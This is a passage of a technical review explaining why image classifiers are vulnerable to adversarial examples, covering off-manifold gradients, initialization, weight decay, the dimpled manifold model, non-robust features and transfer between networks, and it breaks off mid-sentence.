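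This matches part of what Bordt and colleagues saw during training. The tangent share of the gradient rose at first, as expected if the tangent part grows while the normal part stays fixed. The share then fell, which must have another cause. For example, later layers could have amplified the normal part. The theorem does not strictly apply to either phase, because their network was convolutional and their digits lay on a curved manifold.

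### From a steep gradient to a changed answer

A gradient describes a ReLU network only within one linear region, so a steep gradient does not guarantee that a short step changes the answer. Melamed and colleagues prove this separately, in Theorem 5.1. Suppose $N(x_0)$ is positive. Units with negative output weights then oppose the current answer, and units with positive ones support it. The theorem uses the step

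$$z = \alpha\Big(\sum_{\text{opposing}} \hat w_i - \sum_{\text{supporting}} \hat w_i\Big),$$

with a suitable factor $\alpha$. If $N(x_0)$ is negative, the same formula holds with the roles of the units exchanged.

In many dimensions, random vectors are nearly at right angles to one another. Each $\hat w_i$ therefore overlaps mainly with its own term in the sum, and the step raises the input of every opposing unit and lowers that of every supporting unit. For this to work, the normal directions must far outnumber the hidden units. The theorem requires

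$$\ell \ge 32(m-1)\ln(m^2d).$$

Then, with probability at least $1-5(me^{-\ell/16}+d^{-1/2})$, the step reverses the sign of the output and has length

$$\|z\| \le 8\sqrt{2}\;|N(x_0)|\;\frac{m}{k'}\sqrt{\frac{d}{\ell}},$$

where $k'$ is the number of opposing units that are active at $x_0$. The direction of $z$ is the same for all inputs with the same answer, and only its length depends on the input.

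The condition severely limits the width. With $d=784$ and $\ell=756$, it allows at most three hidden units. With 150,528 inputs and a 43-dimensional subspace, it allows about 209. Melamed and colleagues consider the condition a limitation of their proof technique.

The constants are also too large for the theorem to be informative about small images. With three hidden units, one of them active and opposing, the bound on the step is about 35 times the output. An image of 784 pixels with values around 1 has length about 28, so even for an output of 1 the guaranteed step may be longer than the image. The theorem is informative for large $d$, because the length of an image grows like $\sqrt{d}$ while the bound on the step does not, provided the output stays moderate. In that limit it supports the dimpled manifold account of adversarial examples, which the next section describes.

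### Smaller initial weights and weight decay

If the normal gradient is left over from initialization, smaller initial weights should reduce it. Theorem 6.1 confirms this. When the initial weights have standard deviation $\beta$, the normal gradient is, with the same high probability, at most

$$\beta\sqrt{\frac{2k\ell}{m}}.$$

At the usual $\beta = 1/\sqrt{d}$, this is exactly twice the lower bound. At $\beta = 1/(d\sqrt{2})$, the normal gradient is at most $1/\sqrt{d}$. For 784 inputs, reducing the standard deviation from 0.036 to 0.0009 guarantees a normal gradient of at most 0.036.

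Weight decay shrinks the leftover during training instead. A penalty of $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\|w\|^2$ adds $\lambda w$ to the gradient. For the unused part of the weights, nothing else is in the gradient, so each step of size $\eta$ multiplies that part by $1-\eta\lambda$. After $T$ steps, Theorem 6.2 gives the bound

$$(1-\eta\lambda)^T\sqrt{\frac{2k\ell}{md}}.$$

With a step size of 0.1, a coefficient of 0.0005 and 50,000 steps, the remaining fraction is

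$$(1-0.00005)^{50{,}000} \approx e^{-2.5} \approx 0.08,$$

so about 8% of the initial value is left. To guarantee a normal gradient below $1/\sqrt{d}$ for 784 inputs takes about 74,000 steps. Many training schedules also lower the step size over time, which slows the decay. If the step size falls steadily from 0.1 to zero over the 50,000 steps, about 29% remains. *Solving Inverse Problems with Deep Linear Neural Networks* (2025) derives the same kind of decay, by a fixed factor per step, for the first layer of deep linear networks.

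Melamed and colleagues tested both remedies on networks in which every layer was trained. In one experiment, the data were seven points on a line in the plane, and with default settings the border between the two classes passed close to them. Reducing the initial weights to a third of their default size, or adding weight decay, moved the border much further from the points in the direction perpendicular to the line. A five-layer network behaved similarly.

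A more informative test used three-layer networks on random points from a sphere in a 28-dimensional subspace of a 784-dimensional space, and on MNIST digits projected onto 32 dimensions. Smaller initial weights in the first layer increased the size of the smallest perturbation that changed the network's answer, whether the perturbation was perpendicular to the data subspace or unrestricted. For perturbations within the subspace, that size barely changed. This is strong evidence for the mechanism, because a general change to the network would probably have affected directions both within and perpendicular to the subspace.

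However, weight decay can also worsen the fit. When He and colleagues fitted a function of three variables with two unused inputs added, stronger decay made the output more stable when the unused inputs changed, but it raised the training and test losses.

### Training to convergence

Haldar, Xing and Song (2024), in *Effect of Ambient-Intrinsic Dimension Gap on Adversarial Vulnerability*, object that the effect of the leftover weights fades if training runs long enough. With the logistic loss and no weight decay, the weights of a network that fits its data keep growing, while the leftover part stays the same size. Its share of each first-layer weight vector shrinks toward zero, and in the limit the vector points in the direction of a weighted sum of training inputs. For example, if the output weights and the trained part of the first layer both grow tenfold, the output on the data grows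 100-fold, but the normal gradient grows only tenfold. To first order, a normal step then has to be ten times as long to change the answer.

This objection is correct in the limit of infinite training, but practical training stops well before then. The gradient of the logistic loss shrinks exponentially as the output grows, so Melamed and colleagues estimate that progress effectively ends once the smallest correct output is around $\ln^2 d$. Haldar and colleagues accept that initialization matters in finite training.

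Their own explanation relies on what the network learns rather than on leftover weights. They assume that the data form clusters, each with one label, and that each cluster has its own small random offset in the normal directions. The offsets then carry information about the labels, and the network learns to use it. They prove that, at convergence, a normal perturbation can change the answer, and that the largest change it makes to any one coordinate goes to zero as the number of normal directions grows.

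In their simulations, smaller initial weights and weight decay helped only slightly, as expected if the harmful normal weights come from the data. Both explanations can hold at once, because a few dozen clusters have offsets in at most a few dozen independent directions. Without further noise, the weights in all the other normal directions keep their initial values.

Haldar and colleagues added normal directions to real images by putting grey borders around MNIST digits, which leaves the distances between images unchanged. Convolutional networks trained on images with wider borders were easier to fool, even with a limit on the total length of the perturbation. Enlarging the images from 28 by 28 to 34 by 34 pixels would hardly change the bound of Melamed and colleagues, raising it from 0.491 to 0.494 for a 28-dimensional subspace. But their theorem does not cover convolutional networks, so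 the experiment doesn't show which explanation is right.

### Curved manifolds

Gradient descent does not change the part of the weights that is perpendicular to every training input. On a curved manifold, it does change the weights along some normal directions. In the earlier example of a circle in three-dimensional space, if the circle is centred on the origin, training changes the weights along every direction in the circle's plane, including the normal direction that points away from the centre. Only the part of the weights perpendicular to the plane stays at its initial value.

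Melamed and colleagues leave open the case of curved manifolds. They ask what conditions on the manifold, the data distribution and the network let a small perturbation perpendicular to the tangent space change the network's prediction.

Frozen directions can also be realistic. A thousand photographs with 150,528 values each span at most 1,000 dimensions, so at least 149,528 directions stay frozen in a fully connected first layer. Some of these directions may be changes that occur in other photographs but not in these thousand.

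Larger datasets can leave many directions empty too. *Explaining high-dimensional text classifiers* represents each film review in the IMDB dataset by 32,000 numbers, 64 for each of 500 words. Practically all the variation lies in 6,000 directions, although this is partly because padding fills up the shorter reviews. (Token embeddings that are rarely trained raise a similar problem in language models, which a later section covers.)

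### Data that lie only near a subspace

Most real datasets vary at least a little in nearly every direction, so the weights in the low-variance directions do train, but slowly. In a linear model with squared error, if the inputs have standard deviation $\sigma$ in some direction independent of the others, each step with learning rate $\eta$ multiplies the error of the corresponding weight by about $1-\eta\sigma^2$. Training time is therefore proportional to $1/\sigma^2$, so a direction with a hundredth of the usual spread takes 10,000 times as many steps. He and colleagues prove the same scaling for deep linear networks near their solution.

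In principal component analyses by Melamed and colleagues, 86 directions contain 90% of the variance in MNIST, and the last 5% is spread over 631 directions. The average variance per direction is about 130 times smaller in the second group. On CIFAR-10, the corresponding ratio is about 520.

Nor does the weight in a low-variance direction necessarily end up near zero. Even if the variation there is pure noise, it correlates slightly with the targets by chance. With $N$ examples the chance correlation is around $1/\sqrt{N}$, and exploiting it takes a weight of order

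$$\frac{1}{\sigma\sqrt{N}}.$$

For $\sigma = 0.01$ and 10,000 examples, this is of order 1. Longer training can therefore make the network more sensitive in a normal direction than it was at initialization, unless there are many more than $1/\sigma^2$ examples.

When a low-variance direction is useful, slow learning keeps its weight too small for a while, whereas the weight on an irrelevant normal direction can stay too large. Haldar, Xing and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Vulnerability due to On-Manifold Inseparability*, give the example of telling birds from insects. Wing length varies a lot and separates most of them, but some insects have longer wings than the smallest birds. The presence of a beak distinguishes these cases, but it varies little, so the network learns it late.

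Haldar and colleagues predict that networks will become more robust long after fitting their data. They trained convolutional networks for 1,000 epochs on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images. The training loss was near zero after about ten epochs, but accuracy under attack kept rising. It rose faster with an optimizer that takes larger steps in directions where the loss curves little. With that optimizer, MNIST accuracy reached about 80% under attacks that changed each pixel by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. CIFAR-10 networks also improved over 4,000 epochs, but networks with batch normalization did not. Humayun and colleagues had seen the same late improvement, also without batch normalization.

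The high accuracies need a further check, because some of the apparent robustness may be another effect of softmax saturation. The attack follows the gradient of the loss, which can become too small to be useful when a network is extremely confident.

### Deeper and convolutional layers

In a deep fully connected network, the argument applies to each layer separately. The gradient for a later layer's weights is a weighted sum of that layer's inputs, so the weights also stay at their initial values along directions those inputs never occupy. Later layers also transform any off-manifold change that passes through the frozen first-layer weights, and He and colleagues' bound on the resulting change in the output contains the product of the later layers' norms. The width of the later layers does not by itself prevent this change, because training without off-manifold examples does not teach the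 network to filter it out.

In a convolutional layer, by contrast, a 3 by 3 pixel filter on a colour image has 27 weights, and its gradient is a weighted sum of image patches with 27 values each. Patches from many photographs vary in all 27 directions, so none of the filter's weights are strictly frozen. The weights may still train slowly along fine patterns with little variance, but the theorems above do not cover the normal gradient of such a network.

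Belrose and Scherlis (2024), in *Understanding Gradient Descent through the Training Jacobian*, measured how much of the initialization survives training by computing the derivative of the final weights with respect to the initial weights. They used a small network with 4,810 parameters, trained on images of digits. Along about 3,000 directions in parameter space, training left changes to the initial weights almost unaltered. Changing the final weights along these directions had virtually no effect on predictions for test digits, but a much larger effect on predictions for white noise and for digits with inverted colours.

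When Belrose and Scherlis trained on white noise instead of digits, hardly any such directions remained, so the structure of the data must be responsible. Shuffling the labels made little difference, as the derivation predicts. However, the result concerns the network's output at off-manifold points, not its sensitivity in normal directions at a digit.

A similar pattern appeared in LeNet-5, a convolutional network with 61,706 parameters, where most changes to the initial weights kept their size through training. Whether the changes also kept their direction could not be computed, so this result does not show that LeNet-5 behaves like the smaller network.

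### Adam

Adam, the optimizer used to train many current networks, divides each coordinate of the gradient by a running estimate of that coordinate's typical size, so the update is generally no longer a weighted sum of training inputs. Suppose every input is a multiple of $(2,1)$. Plain gradient descent moves the weights only along $(2,1)$. Adam's first step changes both weights by the same amount, so it also moves them perpendicular to the data, by a third as much as it moves them along it.

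The exception is an input coordinate that is always zero, such as a pixel that is black in every image. The gradient for the weights attached to it is always zero, and Adam's rescaling leaves it at zero. Adam therefore keeps the weights of unused pixels at their initial values, but it can still change the weights along unused combinations of pixels.

Even so, Adam does not erase the initialization. The unused part of the first-layer weights does not affect the outputs for training data, so it does not affect the gradients or Adam's steps. Without weight decay, training shifts this part by an amount that does not depend on its initial values. This would fit the LeNet-5 result, since that network was trained with Adam. Whether the shift makes the normal gradient larger or smaller is an open question.

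Weight decay can also be much faster under Adam. If the penalty is part of the gradient, the weight of an always-black pixel receives no other gradient, and Adam enlarges the penalty to a full step. With a step size of 0.001, a weight of 0.036 would be close to zero after about 40 steps. AdamW, a common variant, applies the decay without enlarging it, so the weight shrinks as slowly as in the earlier calculation.

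### Unrelated gradients in different networks

If the normal gradient comes from random initial weights, two networks with separate initializations should have unrelated normal gradients, even if they have the same training data. *Explaining high-dimensional text classifiers* proves this in the setting of Melamed and colleagues. When the normal directions make up a constant share of all directions and a constant share of the units is active, the cosine of the angle between the two normal gradients is, with high probability, at most of order

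$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{\ell}}.$$

For $\ell = 756$, that is about 0.04, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular directions. The tangent parts should agree more because both networks learn them from the same data.

The paper uses this contrast to explain the decisions of text classifiers. Its method is to train several networks on the same data from different starting weights and compute the gradient with respect to the embedding of each word in a text. The method discards words with very large gradients, which probably point mostly off the manifold, and picks the ten remaining words whose gradients agree best across the networks. For a negative film review, the selection included "poor story" and "impossible plot", while the words with the largest gradients were mostly neutral.

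Such examples are weak evidence for the prediction, since the method could pick sensible words for other reasons. A direct test would train several networks on data with a known manifold and compare their normal gradients. In work closer to such a test, Belrose and Scherlis found that networks with different random seeds largely agree on which parameter directions training leaves unchanged, as expected if the data determine those directions. The parameter values along those directions can then differ between networks. However, adversarial examples often work on several networks at once, which would be surprising if they depended only on these values left over from initialization.

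## Do off-manifold directions explain adversarial examples?

Off-manifold directions largely explain why adversarial examples lie so close to real images, but not why an adversarial example made for one network often fools another. For this to happen, the networks must have similar sensitivities, and experiments with deliberately mislabelled images suggest that networks learn some of these from the data.

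### The dimpled manifold model

A classifier's decision boundary is the surface where its answer switches from one class to another. In *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning*, Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel (2021) argue that this boundary runs almost along the data manifold rather than cutting through it. In their model, a boundary between cats and guacamole passes slightly below the cat images and slightly above the guacamole images.

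They divide training into two phases. In the clinging phase, which is usually fast, the boundary moves very close to the manifold. In the slower dimpling phase, the boundary forms shallow bulges that put the training images on the correct side. They compare the boundary to a metal sheet bent by small hammer blows, most of which push it towards the manifold.

A steep slope in the normal direction keeps the dimples shallow. Suppose the output is $h(x) + sz$, where $h(x)$ is +1 for cats and −1 for guacamole, and $z$ is the height above the manifold. The boundary lies at $z = -h(x)/s$, which is 0.2 away from each image when $s=5$ and 0.02 away when $s=50$. Both networks fit the data equally well, but the steeper one has a flatter boundary and closer adversarial examples. The model also explains why the perturbations look like noise, because the shortest way from a cat to the guacamole side is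 straight down off the manifold rather than towards real pictures of guacamole.

Shamir and colleagues observed both phases in a two-layer network with 4,000 hidden units, trained on points along a line in the plane or on a plane in three-dimensional space. The decision boundary came very close to the data within a few epochs and then bent around the points.

They also mapped lists of 128 random numbers to points in 3,072 dimensions, with labels that depended linearly on the 128 numbers. After training, they took one step from each point towards the opposite class and compared its length with the length of its tangent part:

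| Map to 3,072 dimensions | Length of step ÷ length of tangent part | Tangent share of squared length |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 1.0001 | 99.98% |
| Trigonometric | 32.8 | 0.09% |
| Polynomial | 18.1 | 0.3% |
| Random direction, for comparison | 4.9 | 4.2% |

The two curved cases are the best evidence for the model, because the steps are far closer to the manifold's normal direction than chance would make them. The linear case limits the model's scope, because when the data is flat and the border between the classes is straight, the network gains nothing from dimples and the step stays on the manifold. The slope along the manifold in this case must be about 70 times the slope normal to it, so any gradient left over from the initial weights was small by comparison.

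For CIFAR-10, they merged the ten classes into two and measured the average distance from 100 images to the boundary after each epoch. This distance fell in the first epochs and then stayed roughly constant. This fits the clinging phase, but the measurement doesn't show in which direction the boundary lies from the images. A boundary that cuts through the manifold could produce the same curve if it passed close to the images.

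### Attacks confined to tangent or normal directions

Shamir and colleagues attacked real images with projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes many small steps along the gradient and keeps the total change within a limit. They also tested two variants, one that projected every step onto the tangent space and one that projected it onto the normal space, with both spaces estimated by an autoencoder. The table gives the average length of the perturbation that changed the network's answer. The last column gives the ratio expected if the gradient were unrelated to the manifold.

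| Dataset | Unrestricted | Normal only | Tangent only | Tangent ÷ unrestricted | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.01 | 1.05 | 3.68 | 3.6 | 7.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.30 | 0.305 | 1.87 | 6.2 | 4.9 |
| ImageNet | 0.15 | 0.152 | 0.849 | 5.7 | 6.5 |

An attack restricted to directions normal to the manifold needs a barely larger perturbation than an unrestricted attack, while one restricted to tangent directions needs a perturbation about four to six times as large. Much of this difference arises because there are far fewer tangent directions than normal ones. Even when the tangent share is at its chance level, $k/d$, a tangent attack needs a perturbation about $\sqrt{d/k}$ times as large. Only the CIFAR-10 network was more sensitive in normal directions than chance would predict, and the MNIST network was clearly better aligned with the manifold than chance.

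In another test, they kept only the tangent part of an ordinary adversarial perturbation. It produced 8%, 4% and 2% of the total change in the logits on the three datasets. This result adds little, because the tangent part made up about 7%, 3% and 3% of the perturbation's squared length, and the two shares are equal when a perturbation follows the gradient.

The estimated tangent spaces may also be inaccurate. The CIFAR-10 autoencoder's reconstructions were on average 7.88 away from the original images, about 26 times the length of an unrestricted adversarial perturbation. Still, the tangent perturbations looked meaningful. One added a loop to a 7, turning it into a 9, and another turned the grass under a plane blue, which made the plane look more like a ship at sea.

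### Features that people cannot see

A rival account holds that adversarial perturbations carry real information about the target class. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, define a feature as any function $f$ from inputs to numbers, scaled to mean 0 and variance 1. With labels $y = \pm 1$, a feature is useful if it correlates with the label:

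$$\mathbb{E}[\,y f(x)\,] \ge \rho > 0.$$

It is robustly useful if some correlation remains after an attacker has chosen the worst allowed perturbation $\delta$ for each input:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\inf_{\delta}\, y f(x+\delta)\big] \ge \gamma > 0.$$

A useful non-robust feature predicts the label on ordinary inputs but stops doing so reliably when the inputs are adversarially perturbed. Ordinary training optimizes only for accuracy, so it doesn't favor robust features over non-robust ones.

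To test whether perturbations contain such features, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set that looks mislabelled:

1. Train an ordinary classifier.
2. Give each training image a new target class, and perturb the image slightly until the classifier predicts that class.
3. Label the image with the target class. A picture that still looks like a dog may now have the label "cat".
4. Train a new network on these images, and test it on unmodified images with their true labels.

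The target class was either random or set by a fixed rule that gave every image of one class the same new class. Restricted ImageNet is a version of ImageNet with a few broad classes.

| Training set | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed, random target | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed, target by fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

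The fixed rule gives the stronger result because what people see in an image also predicts its new label. A network that learned only from visible shapes would label every dog a cat and get nearly all test images wrong.

A linear model can't learn anything useful from a perturbation in a direction where real data never vary. Suppose again that all data lie on the plane $z=0$, and that the class is the sign of $x$. An attacker who moves points along $z$ makes $z$ a good predictor of the new labels. But $z$ is zero for every real input, so what the model learns about $z$ doesn't help at test time. By this reasoning, the perturbations used by Ilyas and colleagues must lie at least partly along directions in which real images vary.

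Shamir and colleagues offer a geometric interpretation that doesn't rely on predictive features. If the first network's boundary runs a distance $\varepsilon$ below the cats, the attack moves each cat down by $2\varepsilon$ and each guacamole image up by $2\varepsilon$. The second network's boundary follows this displaced surface and then bends by $\varepsilon$ to fit the new labels. It ends up above the displaced cats but below the original ones, close to where the first boundary was, so the second network classifies real cats correctly.

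This reading depends heavily on the clinging phase. All the displaced cat images lie below the original manifold and all the displaced guacamole images lie above it, so a flat boundary along the manifold would separate them without any dimples. But that boundary would not assign the test images to either class.

### Nakkiran's counterexample

Some adversarial examples carry no useful features. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, attacked a ResNet18 trained on CIFAR-10 while keeping ten other ResNet18s correct. Each step lowered the first network's loss for the target class and the other networks' average loss for the true class. Nakkiran then tested the perturbed images on freshly trained networks and repeated the relabelling experiment with a fixed rule:

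| Attack | Fools the attacked network | Fools a new network | Relabelled training: accuracy on true labels | Accuracy on shifted labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, limit per pixel | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Nakkiran, limit per pixel | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |
| PGD, limit on total length | 99.9% | 82.5% | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Nakkiran, limit on total length | 99.3% | 1.7% | 2.8% | 70.8% |

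The new network trained on images with Nakkiran's perturbations learned the visible shapes and their shifted labels, and almost nothing about the true labels. This is a problem for the geometric reading too, because these perturbations also push images across the first network's boundary. If there were only one normal direction, the new network should have learned from them just as well as it did from PGD's. There must be many normal directions that differ in what a new network can learn from them.

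Nakkiran also shows that a network can be fragile without any non-robust features in the data. In a made-up task, images are almost entirely black (−1) or almost entirely white (+1), and 10% of the labels are wrong. A simple linear rule withstands changes of 0.9 per pixel. A ResNet18 was robust after one epoch of training, but once it had trained long enough to fit the wrong labels too, a change of 0.01 altered its answer on almost all test images.

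Nakkiran also objects to the definition of non-robust features. For every robust feature there is a non-robust one that agrees with it on all real data. In the example with data on $z=0$, the features $x$ and $x+100z$ are equally useful, but only the second is fragile. The definition therefore doesn't separate hidden patterns in the data from arbitrary sensitivity off the manifold, though the relabelling experiment can at least partly distinguish them.

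Ilyas and colleagues reply that they claimed only that some adversarial examples come from features, not that all do. They add that the examples that failed to transfer between models were also not useful as training data, as their account predicts.

### Adversarial examples on the manifold

Adversarial examples can lie on the data manifold itself. Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, trained a ReLU network to tell points on a sphere of radius 1 from points on a sphere of radius 1.3, both in 500 dimensions. The network made no errors on 20 million random test points. Yet an attack that returned to the sphere after every step found errors at an average distance of 0.18 from its starting points. By comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points on the inner sphere were 1.25 apart.

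They prove that such errors are unavoidable unless the error rate is extremely low. For an error rate $\mu$ on the inner sphere in $n$ dimensions, the average distance to the nearest error is at most about

$$\frac{\Phi^{-1}(1-\mu)}{\sqrt{n}},$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With $n=500$, an error rate of 1% gives 0.10, and an error rate of one in ten million gives only 0.23. In high dimensions, almost all of a sphere's surface lies close to any given equator, so even errors confined to a cap around one pole are near most points.

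However, these spheres have 499 tangent directions and one normal direction, whereas photographs are usually thought to have few tangent directions and many normal ones. The highest nearest-neighbour estimate of ImageNet's dimension is about 43. In that many dimensions, an error rate of 1% would allow an average distance of 0.35 to the nearest error. In Gilmer and colleagues' experiments, the attack found no errors below 100 dimensions. Their result shows that adversarial examples can lie on the manifold, but not that such errors are common for photographs.

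Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018), in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, looked for both kinds in images. They built one dataset by shifting, scaling, shearing and rotating letters from 1,000 fonts, so they knew the manifold exactly. The closest point on the manifold to an ordinary adversarial example was almost always the original letter, which means the perturbation was nearly at right angles to the manifold. They found the same on handwritten characters, where they approximated the manifold with the subspace spanned by 50 neighbouring images. But a random perturbation of a 784-pixel image would also keep about 97% of its length after its component in such a subspace was removed.

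On-manifold adversarial examples also existed but were much harder to find. They involved recognisable changes, such as removing the tail of an 8. Stutz and colleagues regard them as ordinary generalization errors. More training data made the networks more resistant to them but did not change the networks' resistance to unrestricted attacks.

The most informative experiment uses curves drawn by a known generator. Kindermans and Staats (2022), in *When adversarial examples are excusable*, trained a ResNet-34 on 66 million images of 60 by 60 pixels to decide whether a curve crosses itself. Because a program computes the true label of any curve, they could check whether an attack had really produced an error:

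| Network and attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training, no attack | 98.75% |
| Ordinary training, best attack along the manifold | 94.8% |
| Ordinary training, barely visible attack on the pixels | 12.86% |
| Training with pixel noise, same attack on the pixels | 92.84% |

Restricting the attack to the manifold cut errors by more than 90%. The manifold's smaller number of directions does not explain the drop, because Kindermans and Staats tried nine step sizes and longer steps along the manifold did not help the attack. The remaining errors also tended to be closer to the true border between the classes, where people also find the images hard to classify.

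Training with noise gives the network labelled examples off the manifold, and it removed about as many errors. This strongly supports an off-manifold explanation for these images, but is weaker evidence about photographs, which may contain many predictive patterns that drawn curves lack. Noise training has also helped much less on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and Kindermans and Staats found it less effective at twice the resolution when they scaled the attack to match.

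### How much of image space a class fills

The decision boundary is close to an image in many directions. Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, searched around 100 CIFAR-10 test images for the nearest boundary point, then repeatedly for the nearest one at right angles to all previous directions. The distance grew only slowly over 50 directions. A linear classifier with ten classes would have at most nine such directions, so the others must exist because the boundary curves. The boundary was usually close between these directions too, which contradicts the older idea that adversarial examples sit in rare, isolated pockets. The measurements leave out boundary points beyond the valid range of pixel values, which excluded up to 60% of the sampled directions in the ordinary network.

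Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, study the set of all inputs to which a network gives one class a probability above 0.9. They start from random noise, follow the gradient until the network is confident, and measure how many directions the resulting images vary in. If $\lambda_j$ is the variance along the $j$-th principal direction, their measure is

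$$\frac{\left(\sum_j \lambda_j\right)^2}{\sum_j \lambda_j^2},$$

which equals $k$ if the variance is spread evenly over $k$ directions.

| Images | Available dimensions | Images the network is confident about | Natural images of one class |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ordinary WideResNet | 3,072 | about 3,060 | about 10 |
| ImageNet, ordinary ResNet-50 | 150,528 | over 130,000 | about 20 |

For ImageNet, the threshold was 0.8. Salvatore and colleagues argue that a set this large comes close to every image, so a small change to an image of a dog can move it into the "cat" set. Across 18 CIFAR-10 networks, the dimension fell as accuracy under attack rose, though they show the correlation only in plots. For the most robust networks, the dimension was still about 250.

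This is good evidence that networks give confident answers at off-manifold points, but weaker evidence that those points explain adversarial examples. The search starts from noise, which varies in every direction, so images that need only a small change to reach the set keep nearly all of that variation. The measured dimension therefore partly reflects how far the images moved from noise. Robust networks need larger changes, so their lower measured dimension may be a result of their robustness rather than its cause.

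A large set also need not be close to real images. In Nakkiran's black-and-white task, the robust linear rule assigns about half of all possible images to each class. Both sets have nearly full dimension, yet real images are far from the boundary. Salvatore and colleagues partly address this by measuring distances from natural images of other classes as well as from noise. The distances from natural images were slightly shorter, and the two were correlated across networks.

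### Transfer between separately trained networks

Nakkiran's ordinary PGD examples fooled a new ResNet18 into the same wrong class 52.1% or 82.5% of the time, although the networks had different initial weights. Leftover random weights alone would not explain this, because they leave the two networks' gradients normal to the manifold nearly perpendicular. If those gradients had equal length and the cosine of about 0.04 calculated earlier, a step that changed the first network's output by 10 would change the second's by only about 0.4, and half the time the change would be in the wrong direction.

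The dimpled manifold model does not predict the transfer of adversarial examples between networks either. Shamir and colleagues call transfer the main remaining mystery and hope that the shared shape of the manifold will explain it. But a shared manifold only determines which directions are normal to it. There are thousands of these directions, so two networks could both be steep off the manifold without sharing a steep direction. The size of the class-confident sets also fails to predict transfer, because it does not determine which step reaches the set.

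If networks share features, adversarial examples should transfer between them. Ilyas and colleagues tested a further consequence by training five architectures on relabelled images made with a ResNet-50. The ResNet-50's adversarial examples most often fooled the architectures that had learned most from these images. Five architectures is a small sample, but Nakkiran's adversarial examples fit the same trend, since they don't transfer to other networks and networks don't learn from training on them.

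*Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) gives a more specific mechanism. When a network represents more features than it has dimensions, their directions overlap, and an attack can exploit the overlap. Correlations in the data influence which features overlap. Attacks transferred 98% of the time between networks trained on data whose features were all correlated, 33% when features were correlated in pairs, and 5% when they were uncorrelated. In these experiments, reliable transfer therefore required data that led the networks to arrange their features similarly, in addition to similar training.

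Adversarial examples also transfer less widely than often assumed. In *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026), transfer was weak between ordinary classifiers and stronger between adversarially trained ones, even across architectures. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) also found that examples made on adversarially trained networks transfer better, and attributed this to the visually meaningful features these networks share. Ordinary networks therefore probably have both shared and individual weaknesses, and leftover weights are still a plausible source of the individual ones.

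Nakkiran pictures the shared part of the gradient as lying on the manifold and the individual part as pointing off it, but does not project either part onto an estimated tangent space. The shared part could instead be normal to the manifold at the attacked image, just as the horizontal direction is normal to two sides of the square loop described earlier.

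## Why do the gradients of robust networks look like the data?

Robust training reduces a network's sensitivity mainly in directions that don't affect how well it fits the labels, and most of these are normal to the data manifold. The remaining input gradient lies more along the manifold, so it looks more like a realistic change to the image. Experiments support this trend well, but there is less support for the stronger claim that a robust network's gradient lies mostly along the manifold.

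### Perceptually aligned gradients

Changing the pixels of a photograph to raise an ordinary convolutional network's score for another class usually makes the photograph grainy. If the network was adversarially trained, the photograph comes to resemble the other class. Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019), in *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, found the same effect with randomized smoothing, which averages a classifier's outputs over noisy copies of the input. According to *A Unified Contrastive Energy-based Model* (2022), robust classifiers can also turn random noise into images comparable in quality to those of BigGAN, a leading image generator of its time.

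Adversarial training also increases the share of the gradient that is tangent to the data manifold. On the generated digits of Bordt and colleagues, it raised the tangent part from 0.31 to 0.68 of the gradient's length, or from about 10% to 46% of its squared length. The average squared slope per tangent direction rose from 11 to 87 times the average per normal direction. Even so, more than half of the squared gradient was still normal to the manifold.

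### Robustness and alignment as the same quantity

The most developed explanation comes from Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju, in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* They start with two definitions. Let $g$ be the input gradient of one output, $P$ the projection onto the tangent space and $u$ random noise. The network has relative off-manifold robustness $\rho$ if

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}\,\big[f(x+(I-P)u)-f(x)\big]^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\big[f(x+u)-f(x)\big]^2} \le \rho,$$

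and on-manifold gradient alignment $\rho$ if

$$\frac{\|g-Pg\|^2}{\|g\|^2} \le \rho.$$

The second fraction is the normal share of the gradient. The paper's first theorem is that the two fractions are equal in the limit of small Gaussian noise. By the noise formula given earlier, the expected squared change in the output is about $\sigma^2\|g\|^2$ when each coordinate of $u$ has variance $\sigma^2$. Projecting the noise onto the normal directions first gives $\sigma^2\|(I-P)g\|^2$, and $\sigma^2$ cancels in the ratio.

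This theorem relates two descriptions of the same number but does not explain why robust training makes that number small. To first order, the ratio is at most 1, and the normal part of the noise has less effect than the tangent part only if the ratio is below 1/2.

Curvature matters when the noise is larger, because a long step normal to the manifold can end on another part of it. The network's function can also curve along that step. Paiton and colleagues found that adversarial training moves decision boundaries away from images and makes them flatter, which suggests that a robust network's gradient describes the network's behaviour over a larger neighbourhood.

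### The signal manifold

Some realistic changes to an image are irrelevant to its label. If cats and dogs appear in front of the same variety of backgrounds, changing the background moves an image along the data manifold but should not affect the answer. Srinivas and colleagues therefore use a mask to divide each image into a signal and a distractor. The signal is the smallest set of pixels that leaves the remaining pixels, the distractor, statistically independent of the label. The signal manifold is the surface on which the signal varies.

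This division is not always useful. Plain MNIST has no distractor, since the whole digit matters and the background is blank. In a dataset with many varied classes, the backgrounds may give information about the class.

Their second theorem concerns the Bayes-optimal classifier, which gives each class its true probability given the image. For equally common classes, its gradient is

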